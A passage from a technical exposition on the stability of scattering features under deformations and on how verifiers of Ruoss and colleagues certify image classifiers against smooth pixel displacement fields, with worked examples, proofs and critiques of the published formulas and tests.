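‖S(f_τ) − S(f)‖ ≤ C · m · ‖f‖ · (2^−J · max|τ| + L · max|∇τ| + max|Hτ|).

∇τ is the gradient of the field, which measures how fast the displacement changes from place to place. Hτ contains the second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. The constant C depends on the wavelets but not on the picture or the field. The factor L is at least 1 and grows only logarithmically. Mallat notes that the larger of J and 1 can replace L.

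The table gives the size of each term, without the factor L, for four fields in a picture 100 pixels wide with a 32-pixel window.

| Field | Displacement term | Gradient term | Second-derivative term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 2 pixels | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal stretch by 5% about the centre | 0.078 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ripple of 0.1 pixel, wavelength 40 pixels | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Ripple of 0.1 pixel, wavelength 4 pixels | 0.003 | 0.157 | 0.247 |

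The displacement term shrinks as the averaging window grows, because small shifts barely change an average over a wide window. The gradient term does not shrink, since a stretch changes the shapes in a picture and not just their position. The second-derivative term is 0 for a uniform stretch but large for a field that repeatedly alternates between stretching and squeezing. The two ripples move pixels equally far, yet the bound is many times larger for the shorter one. Bruna and Mallat omit the second-derivative term from their version of the bound because it is negligible for sufficiently smooth fields.

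The proof compares deforming the picture before filtering it with filtering it first and deforming the result. The order matters for wavelet filtering, and Mallat bounds the discrepancy by the gradient and second-derivative terms. It does not matter for taking absolute values, which treats each point separately. Each layer can add another discrepancy of the size Mallat bounds, so m appears in the overall bound. The displacement term comes from the final averaging.

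### Hölder classes and the threshold at 1

Mallat assumed that the field has second derivatives. Nicola and Trapasso (2022), in *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity*, asked how smooth the field must be for the bound to hold. They measured smoothness by Hölder classes, written C^α, where a larger α means a smoother field.

For α between 0 and 1, a field belongs to C^α if it is bounded and some constant c satisfies

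|τ(x) − τ(y)| ≤ c · |x − y|^α for all points x and y.

With α = 1/2, moving two points four times closer together only halves the allowed difference between their displacements. The field can therefore be infinitely steep at some points, like the graph of √x at 0. With an exponent of 1, the inequality limits the slope, and the field is called Lipschitz. Above 1, the field must have a gradient that satisfies the inequality with the exponent reduced by 1, so for a field in C^1.5 the gradient's exponent is 1/2.

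Nicola and Trapasso proved that stability holds for every α above 1. The bound looks like Mallat's, except that the smallest constant c for the gradient replaces the second-derivative term. The gradient must still be at most 1/2.

Below 1, they constructed a counterexample in one dimension. The signal is f(x) = x over some interval, and the deformation is a ripple of height A/N and frequency N. The slope of the ripple is about A, whatever N is. Because f(x) = x on the interval, the deformation adds the ripple to the signal there. If N is large, the ripple and the original signal fall into different wavelet bands, so the features change by at least a fixed fraction of the ripple's norm.

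We next keep N fixed and shrink the signal and the ripple together, halving their width at every step. The signal's values grow just enough to keep its norm the same. The displacement also halves at every step, but its slope does not change. After 20 steps, the largest displacement is about a millionth of its original value, and the constant c for α = 1/2 is about a thousandth of its original value. But Nicola and Trapasso prove that the change in the features never falls below a fixed positive number, so no bound proportional to the C^α size of the field can hold when α is below 1.

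Every field in this sequence is infinitely differentiable, and none folds the line. The bound fails because a field's C^α size, with α below 1, can tend to 0 while its slope stays the same. The signals must also become ever finer. For any single signal whose derivative has a finite norm, and for fields with slope at most 1/2, the features change in proportion to the displacement, but the constant depends on the signal and grows as the signal gets sharper.

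The case of exactly 1 is still open. Nicola and Trapasso expect a bound with only the displacement and gradient terms, but say a proof is out of reach for now. They prove a slightly weaker bound for signals with no frequencies above R, in which the gradient term is multiplied by (1 + 2^J R)^ε for any ε > 0. With ε = 0.1, making R a thousand times larger only about doubles this factor, though the constant C depends on ε. The proof also assumes an estimate for the scattering features that they could confirm only in one dimension.

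### Smooth deformations can still defeat other filters

Whether a smooth deformation field is harmless also depends on the filters. In *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering*, Getter and Trapasso (2026) studied filters that cover narrower frequency bands than wavelets. These filters resolve directions or repeating patterns more finely. In wave atoms, one such family, the width of a band grows only with the square root of its frequency. At frequency 1,024 the band is about 32 wide, so a deformation gradient of about 1/32 can move a wave into the next band, while at frequency 1,048,576 a gradient of about 1/1,024 is enough.

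Getter and Trapasso prove that, for these narrower filters, deformations can change the features by a fixed amount even when the displacement and all its derivatives are arbitrarily small. They also show that the features are stable if the picture itself is smooth enough, and determine how smooth it must be. Wavelets don't have this problem because their bands widen in proportion to frequency.

### The flow limit as a limit on slope

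γ limits how much the displacement vectors of adjacent pixels can differ, so it bounds the field's slope per pixel. If the field between pixels is filled in by bilinear interpolation, its slope stays bounded but it can have kinks where two cells meet, so it is Lipschitz but usually not smoother. The flow limit therefore puts the field exactly at the smoothness threshold that Nicola and Trapasso left open. Getter and Trapasso do prove stability for Lipschitz fields, but their theorem excludes wavelets.

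On a fixed grid there is no sharp threshold, because the displacement limit keeps the differences between neighbouring vectors to at most 2δ. The contrast appears as the grid becomes finer. Suppose pixels may move by 1% of the picture's width. In a picture 100 pixels wide, δ is 1 and neighbouring vectors can differ by up to 2, while in one 1,000 pixels wide, δ is 10 and they can differ by up to 20. A displacement limit alone therefore allows steeper fields at higher resolution, whereas γ = 0.1 allows the same maximum slope at every resolution.

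### Why a field with γ below 1/2 cannot fold the picture

A deformation folds a picture if two different points of the new picture take their colour from the same point of the old one. A short calculation shows that this cannot happen when γ is below 1/2.

Take a cell whose four corners have the displacement vectors a at the lower left, b at the lower right, c at the upper left and d at the upper right. At a fraction s of the way across and t of the way up, the interpolated vector is

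τ = (1 − s)(1 − t)a + s(1 − t)b + (1 − s)t·c + st·d.

Its rate of change in the horizontal direction is

∂τ/∂s = (1 − t)(b − a) + t(d − c).

Both b − a and d − c are differences between adjacent pixels, so each of their coordinates lies between −γ and γ. The same is true of any weighted mean of the two, and the same bound holds in the vertical direction. Every entry of the field's Jacobian, the 2 by 2 matrix of its rates of change, is therefore at most γ in absolute value. The Jacobian's ∞-norm is the larger of the two row sums of absolute values, so it is at most 2γ.

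Following the straight line between two points x and y of the picture, one gets

‖τ(x) − τ(y)‖∞ ≤ 2γ · ‖x − y‖∞.

Suppose x and y take their colour from the same place, so that x + τ(x) = y + τ(y). Then x − y = τ(y) − τ(x), and the inequality gives ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ 2γ · ‖x − y‖∞. When 2γ < 1, this holds only if x = y. Mallat's condition on the gradient rules out folding for the same reason, and any field with γ up to 1/4 satisfies it.

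The limit of 1/2 cannot be raised. Let a = (0.5, 0.5), b = c = (0, 0) and d = (−0.5, −0.5), which is admissible for γ = 0.5. The lower-left and upper-right pixels both take their colour from the centre of the cell. Replacing 0.5 with 0.6 throughout makes the two sampling points cross over, so the picture folds.

If the displacement limit is below 0.25 in the T∞ norm, no flow limit is needed to prevent folds, because neighbouring vectors then differ by less than 0.5. A deformation without folds can still look unnatural, because edges can become slightly ragged.

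### From stable features to a label

Suppose a classifier works on scattering features and keeps its label as long as they move by less than some distance r. If the right-hand side of Mallat's bound were below r, the label would be certified for every deformation field of that size. But Mallat proves that a constant C exists without giving its value, so we can't check this condition from the theorem alone. Even if C were 1, the bound for a 5% stretch with m = 3 would allow the features to move by at least 15% of the picture's norm, because it has to hold for every picture.

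The theorem also depends on the wavelets. A trained network learns its own filters, and nothing in training makes their frequency bands widen in the right proportion or keeps the layers from magnifying differences between inputs. Bruna and Mallat reported state-of-the-art results on handwritten digits with scattering features, but those results measure accuracy on test digits and don't certify that any label stays the same under deformation.

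## Fields without a smoothness limit: exact intervals for every pixel

The verifier of Ruoss and colleagues (AAAI 2021) first handles fields with no flow limit (γ = ∞) and then adds the limit. Without a flow limit, each pixel can move independently of its neighbours, so the verifier can treat every pixel separately. For each pixel, it needs the lowest and highest colour the pixel can take when it moves by at most δ. These two values give an interval for each pixel, and together the intervals form a box, which both DeepPoly and MILP accept as an input set.

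Bilinear interpolation gives the colour at every position, so the interval runs from the minimum to the maximum of a known function over a diamond (T₁), a disc (T₂) or a square (T∞). Ruoss and colleagues derive a short list of positions, called candidates, that always includes one with the lowest colour and one with the highest. Sampling many positions would not be safe, because the true extremes could lie between the samples and the interval would then be too narrow.

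### One formula per grid cell

Interpolation uses a different formula in each cell of the pixel grid, so the method first cuts the reachable area along the grid lines. A pixel away from the border sits where four cells meet, so if δ is at most 1, the cuts leave four pieces, one in each cell. With δ = 1.5 under T∞, they leave 16. Pixels at the border have fewer pieces because the field is not allowed to point outside the picture.

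Let (v, w) be the displacement from the pixel. Within one cell, the colour is always

A + Bv + Cw + Dvw

for four fixed numbers A, B, C and D. To prove this, Ruoss and colleagues multiply out the brackets in the interpolation formula and collect the terms. Take the cell in which v and w both run from 0 to 1. Let the colours be p at the pixel itself, q one step along the first axis, r one step along the second, and s at the diagonal corner. Then

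A = p, B = q − p, C = r − p and D = p − q − r + s.

For the colours 0, 1, 0.4 and 0.8, this gives v + 0.4w − 0.6vw, the same expression as in the earlier interpolation example. If we draw the colours as heights above the grid, D is 0 when the four corners lie on a plane, and otherwise the surface between them is twisted.

### Why the extremes lie on the edge of a piece

With v fixed, the colour inside a piece is linear in w, with slope C + Dv. If the slope is positive, increasing w from any interior point brightens the colour until the point reaches the edge of the piece, and decreasing w darkens it until the point reaches the opposite edge. If the slope is negative, the two directions swap, and if it is zero, the colour stays the same. So every interior point has an edge point at least as bright and another at least as dark, and the search can be limited to the edges.

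The twisted surface has one point where it is level in every direction, at v = −C/D and w = −B/D. This point is a saddle, so the surface rises from it along one diagonal and falls along the other.

### The candidates for each norm

Under T∞, every piece is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Along each side either v or w is constant, so the colour is linear and its extremes lie at the ends. The candidates are therefore the corners of the rectangles. For δ = 0.5 there are nine: the pixel's own position, four points half a step away along one axis, and four half a step away along both. For δ = 1.5 there are 25.

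The diamond for T₁ also has slanted sides, on which w = a ± v for some number a. Substituting this into the formula gives

(A + Ca) + (B ± C + Da)v ± Dv².

This is a parabola, so an extreme can lie at its vertex, v = ∓(B ± C + Da)/(2D), as well as at the ends of the side. The vertex goes on the list only if it falls on the part of the side that belongs to the piece. If D is 0, the colour is linear along the side and there is no vertex. The paper's formula for the vertex omits the term Da. The line before it is complete, so this is probably a copying error, but code based on the printed formula can give intervals that are too narrow.

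For T₂, the curved edge of a piece is an arc of the circle v² + w² = δ². At an extreme inside the arc, a tiny step along the arc must leave the colour unchanged to first order. The direction in which the colour rises fastest, (B + Dw, C + Dv), must then lie along the radius (v, w), so it equals 2λ(v, w) for some number λ. Mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier. Eliminating it gives

w(B + Dw) = v(C + Dv).

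With b = B/D and c = C/D, and with δ² − v² in place of w², this becomes

bw = 2v² + cv − δ².

Squaring both sides and replacing w² once more leaves an equation in v alone:

4v⁴ + 4cv³ + (b² + c² − 4δ²)v² − 2cδ²v + δ²(δ² − b²) = 0.

Ruoss and colleagues derive the same equation through a longer calculation with square roots. The equation has degree four, so it has at most four real solutions. Each solution that gives a point on the arc inside the cell is a candidate, as are the ends of the arc.

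Squaring can introduce solutions that do not satisfy the original equation. These are harmless if the program checks that each point lies in the piece, because the pixel can take the colour at any point there. But missing a true extreme would make the method unsound.

If D is 0, the formulas for b and c divide by zero. The surface is then flat, and the brightest and darkest points of the full circle lie in the direction (B, C) and opposite to it. Ruoss and colleagues also divide by v and w in their derivation. They say neither can be 0 unless δ is 0, which overlooks the point (0, δ) on the circle. This point also lies on a grid line, so it is an end of an arc and already on the list.

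### Example: a white dot

Suppose a picture is black (0) except for one white pixel (1), and δ is 0.5. Consider a black pixel diagonally next to the white one. In the cell between them, A, B and C are 0 and D is 1, so the colour is vw. The other three cells around the black pixel are entirely black, so the lowest colour is 0, leaving only the highest to calculate.

Under T∞, the largest candidate value is 1/4, at the corner (0.5, 0.5). Under T₁, the slanted side is w = 0.5 − v, and the colour along it is 0.5v − v². This is 0 at both ends and reaches its maximum of 1/16 at v = 0.25. The misprinted formula would give −v², which is never above 0, so a verifier that used it would treat the pixel as always black.

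Under T₂, b and c are both 0, so the equation becomes 4v⁴ − v² + 1/16 = 0, or (2v² − 1/4)² = 0. Its solution inside the cell is v = 1/√8, about 0.354. The circle gives the same value for w, so the highest colour is 1/8.

The same calculation gives the intervals for the white pixel and its other neighbours.

| Pixel | T₁ | T₂ | T∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| White pixel | 0.5 to 1 | 0.418 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 |
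| Neighbour above, below, left or right | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Diagonal neighbour | 0 to 0.0625 | 0 to 0.125 | 0 to 0.25 |

The norms give different intervals only where diagonal movement matters. All pixels farther away stay at 0, because every pixel within their reach is also 0. In general, the box is wide near edges and narrow in uniform areas, whereas a limit on brightness changes usually allows every pixel the same range. The intervals stay between 0 and 1, since every interpolated colour is a weighted mean of existing colours.

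### Why approximate roots are a risk

For T∞, the program only has to evaluate the interpolation at a fixed list of points, and for T₁ it also needs a simple formula for the vertex. For T₂ it has to solve an equation of degree four. Ruoss and colleagues warn that approximating the roots, for instance by gradient descent or Newton's method, does not guarantee sound intervals. Exact formulas exist for such equations, but the program uses the Durand–Kerner method. Ruoss and colleagues describe this method as computing the roots analytically, although it is iterative and produces approximations.

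Durand–Kerner starts from four complex numbers as guesses and improves them together. Let f be the polynomial divided by its leading coefficient. In each round, every guess zᵢ moves to

zᵢ − f(zᵢ) / ∏ (zᵢ − zⱼ),

where the product runs over the other three guesses. If those three were already correct, this step would land exactly on the missing root.

The guesses are not guaranteed to converge. Reinke, Schleicher and Stoll (2020), in *The Weierstrass root finder is not generally convergent*, studied the version that updates all guesses at once, under an older name for the method. They proved that for every degree of 3 or more, there is an open set of polynomials for which some starting guesses end up in a cycle of four steps. Because the set is open, small changes to the polynomial do not remove the problem. One example is z³ + z + 180. They also proved that for every polynomial of degree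 3 or more without repeated roots, some starting guesses diverge to infinity.

Such failures are very rare. *The Ehrlich–Aberth root finder is not generally convergent* (Grabbel, Srkalovic and Schleicher, 2026) reports that Durand–Kerner has always succeeded in practice except in obvious cases of symmetry. One such case is a polynomial with real coefficients but some non-real roots. If all the starting guesses are real, they stay real and cannot reach the non-real roots. The equations for T₂ are often of this type. For the white pixel in the example, the equation has two real and two non-real roots, so the program must start from non-real guesses.

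A program can detect when the guesses do not converge and fall back on the T∞ interval, which is wider but always contains the T₂ interval. Small errors in a root it has found matter little, because the colour barely changes near an extreme. In the example, a point on the arc that is off by 0.001 radians gives a colour about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ below the true maximum of 1/8. The interval is then strictly too narrow, but the error would matter only for a network on the verge of changing its label.

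Losing a root altogether is much worse. In the example, v = 1/√8 is a double root, meaning that two of the four roots coincide. If rounding raises the constant term by 10⁻¹⁶, the equation becomes (2v² − 1/4)² = −10⁻¹⁶, which has no real solution, and the computed roots have imaginary parts of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. A program that kept only exactly real roots would discard them and report an upper bound of 0 instead of 1/8.

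Double roots like this are common. In the cells next to the pixel, they occur whenever b is 0 and D is not 0, that is, when the pixel and its neighbour along the first axis have the same colour but the cell as a whole is not flat. Handwritten digits on a black background have many such cells along the edges of their strokes. To avoid the problem, the program can accept roots that are nearly real and move them onto the real line.

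A rigorous solution is to enclose each root in a small region that provably contains it. *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic* (2020) describes a fast program that can, in principle, do this for all solutions of a polynomial system. The verifier could then compute the range of colours over each region and use the ends of that range.

Even exact pixel intervals would not account for rounding inside the network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that a deployed network can behave differently from the one the verifier checked, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. They also note that MILP solvers may rely on heuristics that break soundness.

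### For greyscale images, the box is exact

The box contains every deformed image by construction. For greyscale images, every image in the box also results from some admissible field.

A pixel's reachable area is a diamond, disc or square, perhaps cut off at the border of the picture, and any two points in it can be joined by a straight line that stays inside. The colour changes continuously along this line, even from one cell to the next, because on a shared edge both cells' formulas reduce to the same linear mix of the two pixels at the edge's ends. The pixel therefore takes every colour in its interval along the line from the darkest candidate to the brightest.

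For each pixel of any image in the box, some displacement within the limit produces the required colour. Since γ = ∞, these displacements can be combined in any way, so they form an admissible field that produces the whole image.

In the dot example under T∞, the box includes the image with every pixel at its upper end. The white pixel is 1, its four direct neighbours are 0.5 and its four diagonal neighbours are 0.25, which makes a blurred patch with a total brightness of 4. The box also includes the image with every pixel at its lower end, where only a dot of 0.25 remains. Both images can be produced by deforming the original picture with δ = 0.5.

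The argument would fail with a flow limit, because one pixel's displacement would then restrict its neighbours'. Some combinations of colours in the box would require neighbouring vectors to differ by more than the limit allows.

Since the box is exact and has flat faces, combining it with the MILP encoding of Tjeng and colleagues gives a complete method for greyscale images and ReLU networks. If the solver finds an image in the box with a different label, one can recover a field that produces it. For each pixel, one searches along the line between the displacements that give the darkest and the brightest colour until the colour matches. For example, if a diagonal neighbour of the dot must have colour 0.1 under T∞, the search ends at the displacement (0.316, 0.316), since 0.316² is about 0.1.

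Ruoss and colleagues relied on this completeness when they concluded that one handwritten digit must have an adversarial field that their attack had missed. But they limited most of their MILP runs to five minutes, and they do not report whether the run for this digit reached that limit. If it did, the digit may be robust.

### Why the box is too large for colour images

For a colour image, the method computes separate intervals for red, green and blue, each exact on its own. But a pixel has only one displacement, which determines all three values together.

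Suppose the left half of a picture is pure red, the right half is pure blue, and δ = 0.5. If a pixel in the last red column takes its colour from a point x pixels to its right, its red value is 1 − x and its blue value is x. Taking its colour from the left, above or below changes nothing. Its red value therefore ranges from 0.5 to 1 and its blue value from 0 to 0.5, but the two always add up to 1.

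The box does not capture this connection, so it includes colours that no displacement produces, such as red at 1 with blue at 0.5, or red at 0.5 with blue at 0. Plotted with red on one axis and blue on the other, the possible colours form a line segment, and the box is the full square around it.

Certificates for colour images remain valid, but MILP is no longer complete, because it may find a label change that depends on colours no allowed deformation can produce. MILP cannot use the exact set of possible colours, because the term Dvw generally makes that set curved.

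### The sampling test

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how much larger the box is than the true set of deformed images. They considered it infeasible to compute the true set's volume, so they sampled 10,000 displacement fields with δ = 1, deformed the images with them, and recorded the intervals of values that appeared. These sampled intervals covered 99.10% of the computed bounds on MNIST, 98.84% on CIFAR-10 and 98.76% on ImageNet. They concluded that the bounds are reasonably tight even for colour images.

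The test does not support this conclusion, because it compares the computed box with a sampled box. In the red and blue example, 10,000 random displacements would cover nearly all of both intervals, although the possible colours have zero area in the square. The sampled box therefore contains almost the same impossible colours as the computed one, so the comparison cannot detect them.

The MNIST result confirms this. MNIST images are greyscale, so the box is exact and the true coverage is 100%. The missing 0.90% must come from sampling too few fields or from rounding. The figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are only slightly lower, and sampling alone could explain the difference.

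The percentages are also hard to interpret as volumes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the volume of a box is the product of 3,072 widths. If the samples covered 99% of every interval, the sampled box would have only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume of the computed one. To reach 98.84% by volume, they would have to cover about 99.9996% of each interval on average. If the sampled vectors are spread evenly over the T∞ square, the closest of 10,000 samples is typically 0.01 to 0.02 pixels from any given position, so coverage of around 99% per interval is much more plausible. The published percentages are therefore probably averages of interval widths.

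The volume of the set of deformed images, which Ruoss and colleagues considered infeasible to compute, is zero for images with three colour channels. The two coordinates of a pixel's displacement determine its three colour values, so its possible colours form at most a surface in three-dimensional colour space, and a surface has no volume.

The test does check the program. If the program had missed an important candidate, some sampled colours would probably have fallen outside the computed intervals, and if it had included a position far out of reach, the coverage would probably have been lower. Measuring the impossible colours' effect on certification would require counting the images that are robust to every real deformation but are not certified because of colours that no field can produce. Ruoss and colleagues do not report this count.

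## Smooth fields: linear bounds that tie neighbouring pixels together

A smoothness limit γ does not change where a single pixel can go. Applying the same displacement to every pixel gives a translation, which satisfies every γ, so a pixel can still make any move within the limit δ. Ignoring image borders, each pixel therefore has the same range of colours whether γ is infinite, 0.1 or 0.

The exact pixel intervals for γ = ∞ are thus also the tightest box around the smooth deformations, so a verifier that uses only a box gains nothing from smoothness. Instead, γ restricts which combinations of colours different pixels can have at the same time. Ruoss and colleagues express this restriction with linear relations between pixels in the second half of their method.

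### What the box leaves out

The white dot on a black background, with δ = 0.5 under T∞, shows how loose a box can be. A translation spreads the dot over at most four pixels whose values always add up to 1, but the box allows any total from 0.25 to 4.

The total can reach 4 only if the pixel on the left of the dot takes its colour from half a pixel to its right, and the pixel on the right of the dot from half a pixel to its left. These displacements differ by 1 over two steps, so γ must be at least 0.5. With γ = 0.1, a field can move the sampling points of the eight surrounding pixels 0.1 towards the dot along each axis, for a total of 1.44.

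The rule that no vector may point outside the picture is very restrictive, if taken literally, when γ is small. A pixel in the last column cannot move right at all, so a pixel k columns away can move right by at most kγ. For γ = 0.001 in a picture 28 pixels wide, no pixel can move right by more than 0.027 of a pixel.

However, Ruoss and colleagues' linear constraints, as printed, omit the border rule. For a digit with a black margin, they allow translations up to the full δ, because the margin pixels stay black wherever they take their colour from. A certificate based on them covers such translations too.

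### Two planes for every pixel

The flow limit is a condition on displacements, but the network receives colours. The verifier therefore needs a linear link between the two. For a pixel with displacement (v, w), Ruoss and colleagues look for six numbers such that

λ₀ + λ₁v + λ₂w ≤ colour at (v, w) ≤ μ₀ + μ₁v + μ₂w

for every displacement within the limit. If we draw the colour as a height above the square of possible displacements, the two expressions are planes, one below the surface and one above it. The idea of bounding pixel values by linear functions of a transformation's parameters comes from earlier verifiers, including DeepG, which handles rotations and similar transformations.

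A small linear program finds each plane. For the lower plane, it minimises the total gap

Σ [colour at (v, w) − (λ₀ + λ₁v + λ₂w)]

over the candidate points, under the condition that no gap is negative. With δ = 0.5 there are three unknowns and nine candidates. The upper plane comes from the same program with the signs reversed.

For a pixel away from the border, the candidates lie symmetrically around its original position, so the slopes cancel in the sum and the total gap depends only on λ₀, the plane's height at zero displacement. The program therefore finds the lower plane that is highest at zero displacement and the upper plane that is lowest there.

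The table gives planes for three of the pixels in the dot example. Where several planes are equally good, it shows one of them.

| Pixel | Lower plane | Upper plane |
|---|---|---|
| White pixel | 0.25 | 1 |
| Neighbour with the dot one step along the first axis | 0 | 0.25 + 0.5v |
| Diagonal neighbour with the dot one step along both axes | 0 | 0.125 + 0.125v + 0.125w |

The white pixel's colour falls off in every direction, and a plane cannot follow such a peak, so its planes are flat and add nothing to its interval. The neighbours' upper planes are more useful because each reaches its maximum only when that neighbour moves towards the dot.

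Under a translation, the upper planes for all nine pixels add up to at most 2.5, because opposite neighbours have opposite slopes and the displacements cancel. For a flow limit γ up to 0.5, the bound is 2.5 + 3γ. With γ = 0.1 this gives 2.8, compared with 4 for the box and 1.44 for the field described above. The lower bound stays at 0.25 because the lower planes are flat.

Fitting the planes takes much longer than computing the intervals. Ruoss and colleagues report that fitting took an average of 1.63 seconds per image for MNIST, 5.03 for CIFAR-10 and 236 for ImageNet, whereas computing the intervals never took more than 0.02 seconds. They expect running the programs in parallel to shorten the times.

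### Why checking the candidates is enough

The program checks a plane at nine points, but the proof needs it to hold everywhere in the square. Within one grid cell, the colour is A + Bv + Cw + Dvw. Subtracting the lower plane leaves

(A − λ₀) + (B − λ₁)v + (C − λ₂)w + Dvw,

which has the same form with different numbers. Under T∞, an expression of this form takes its lowest value at one of the candidates. If the gap is not negative at any of them, it cannot be negative anywhere in between.

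This argument would fail with the candidates for T₁, because some of them are vertices of parabolas and subtracting a plane moves a vertex. For the diagonal neighbour in the table, the plane 1/16 − v/8 + w/8 is at least as high as the colour at every T₁ candidate. But at (0.375, 0.125) its height is 0.031 and the colour is 0.047, so it is not a valid upper bound.

Ruoss and colleagues fit their planes to the T∞ candidates. The diamond and the disc lie inside the square, so the same planes are valid for T₁ and T₂, although they may be looser than necessary.

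### The two-pixel network with a smoothness limit

The toy network from the beginning shows why a verifier needs both the planes and the flow limit. Its pixels are x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5, and the displacement limit is 0.5. Suppose they are the two middle pixels of a row in a picture where every row is 0, 0, 0.5, 1. Vertical movement changes nothing because the rows are identical, so let h₀ and h₁ be the horizontal displacements of x₀ and x₁.

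Backsubstitution was enough to certify the original network but not the harder version, in which the constant in neuron b is −0.125. There it leads to

y₂ − y₁ ≥ x₁ − x₀ − 0.125.

The pixel intervals give a lower bound of −0.125, which is reached only when both pixels have the value 0.25. That happens when x₀ takes its colour from half a pixel to the right and x₁ from half a pixel to the left, so both take it from the point midway between them.

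The planes that matter here are

x₀ ≤ 0.125 + 0.25h₀ and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5h₁.

Substituting them gives

y₂ − y₁ ≥ (0.5 + 0.5h₁) − (0.125 + 0.25h₀) − 0.125 = 0.25 + 0.5h₁ − 0.25h₀.

If both displacements can be anything between −0.5 and 0.5, the lowest value is again −0.125, at h₁ = −0.5 and h₀ = 0.5.

Planes alone cannot improve on the intervals when every pixel moves independently. A lower plane never exceeds the pixel's colour value, so its minimum is at most the interval's lower end. DeepG avoids this problem for rotations because all pixels share one angle, which links their planes.

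With γ = 0.25, h₀ and h₁ can differ by at most 0.25. If h₁ is −0.5, then h₀ is at most −0.25, and the bound becomes

0.25 − 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.0625.

This is positive, so the label is certified for all fields with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25. The table compares the methods on both versions of the network.

| Method | Lower bound with constant 0.125 | Lower bound with constant −0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals in every layer | −0.375 | −0.5 |
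| Backsubstitution, then pixel intervals | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Backsubstitution, then planes | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Backsubstitution, then planes with γ = 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| True minimum over smooth fields | 0.375 | 0.125 |

For other values of γ up to 1, the bound in the harder version is 0.125 − γ/4, so certification succeeds when γ is below 0.5.

The label in the harder version is safe even without a smoothness limit, and MILP can prove this from the intervals alone. Here, the smoothness limit makes up for DeepPoly's imprecise ReLU bounds.

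Whether a classifier is robust can also depend on the smoothness limit. Suppose a simpler classifier chooses one label if x₁ − x₀ is above 0.15 and another otherwise. Without a smoothness limit, the difference can fall to 0, which changes the label. With γ = 0.25, the difference is never below 0.25. The planes and the flow limit together give a lower bound of 0.1875, which is above 0.15 and therefore enough to certify the label.

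### The linear program inside DeepPoly

Real images have too many pixels for substitution by hand. After backsubstitution, DeepPoly has a linear expression a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ plus a constant, where the x's are the input pixels. Instead of putting in the ends of the pixel intervals, Ruoss and colleagues minimise this expression with a linear program that has two additional variables for each pixel, the displacements v⁽ⁱ⁾ and w⁽ⁱ⁾. The program has to satisfy four groups of conditions:

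- each pixel value stays in its interval;
- each pixel value lies between its two planes;
- each displacement coordinate lies between −δ and δ;
- for neighbouring pixels i and j, −γ ≤ v⁽ⁱ⁾ − v⁽ʲ⁾ ≤ γ and −γ ≤ w⁽ⁱ⁾ − w⁽ʲ⁾ ≤ γ.

A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels and 1,512 pairs of neighbours, half horizontal and half vertical. Each pair needs four inequalities, an upper and a lower bound on the difference in each of the two displacement coordinates. The table shows how many inequalities the smoothness limit adds, excluding those that bound the range of each displacement. For CIFAR-10, the three colour values of a pixel are assumed to share one displacement.

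| | MNIST, 28 by 28, greyscale | CIFAR-10, 32 by 32, colour |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement variables | 1,568 | 2,048 |
| Inequalities for the planes | 1,568 | 6,144 |
| Inequalities for the flow limit | 6,048 | 7,936 |

Sharing one displacement also links the colour channels. In the previous section's red and blue picture, the box let the two colours vary independently. If the planes for both colours depend on the same displacement, they can exclude some of the impossible colours even when γ is infinite. Ruoss and colleagues do not discuss this effect.

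Standard algorithms solve a linear program in polynomial time, but DeepPoly needs two for each neuron it bounds, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. A network with several thousand neurons can therefore require thousands of linear programs per image.

The extra computation can help in early layers. In the harder toy network, the interval for neuron a is −0.5 to 0.5 and the interval for neuron b is −0.125 to 0.625, so both ReLUs need an approximation. With γ = 0.25, the linear program lowers the upper bound for a to 0.125 and raises the lower bound for b to 0.0625. Neuron b is then always positive, so its ReLU no longer needs an approximation.

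Tjeng and colleagues point out that interval arithmetic gives the best possible bounds on the first layer when the inputs are independent. A flow limit makes the pixels depend on each other, so intervals can be too wide even on that layer, as the bounds for a and b show.

The new conditions apply only to the network's input, so they work with any activation function that DeepPoly supports, including smooth ones such as the sigmoid.

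### Smoothness in the MILP

The MILP version adds the same displacement variables and inequalities to Tjeng and colleagues' exact description of the ReLU network. The solver then minimises the difference between the correct output and another one. All the new variables are continuous, so the number of binary variables does not grow.

DeepPoly enforces the flow limit in a separate program for each bound, so different bounds may come from different displacement fields. For example, the bound for one neuron may come from a field that shifts the picture left, and the bound for the next from a field that shifts it right. In the MILP, the values of all neurons must be consistent with the same field.

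Computing tight neuron bounds before the solver starts also helps, because they reduce the number of switches. In an experiment with brightness changes, Tjeng and colleagues first used the limit on the change to compute these bounds. The mean solving time rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds when they instead computed bounds for arbitrary pictures and imposed the limit only in the final search. They did not test displacement fields, but the result is a reason to use the flow limit when computing the neuron bounds as well as in the final search.

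### Why completeness is lost

The method remains sound because every smoothly deformed image, together with the field that produces it, satisfies all the program's constraints.

The reverse is not true, because the planes also allow colours that the field does not produce. In the dot example, if no pixel moves, the white pixel must have the value 1, but its planes allow anything from 0.25 to 1. The solver may combine a smooth field with such colours and find a label change that is not real. With a flow limit, MILP is therefore no longer complete, even for greyscale images.

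A verifier can still test such a result by applying the solver's field to the original picture and running the network on the deformed image. If the label changes, the field is a genuine counterexample; otherwise the picture remains undecided.

Splitting the range of a displacement makes the planes tighter. In the toy picture, the colour of x₀ is 0 for every displacement to the left and rises linearly to the right, so it is exactly linear in each of the cases h₀ ≤ 0 and h₀ ≥ 0. Treating these cases separately gives the harder network a lower bound of 0.125 in the first and 0.25 in the second, and the smaller of these is the true minimum.

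In most pictures, the term Dvw makes the colour nonlinear within each cell, so one would have to keep splitting the displacement ranges to close the gap. With 1,568 displacement coordinates, splitting each range once would produce 2¹⁵⁶⁸ cases. A practical method would have to split the ranges of only the few displacements that most affect the label.

### Faster methods for linear constraints

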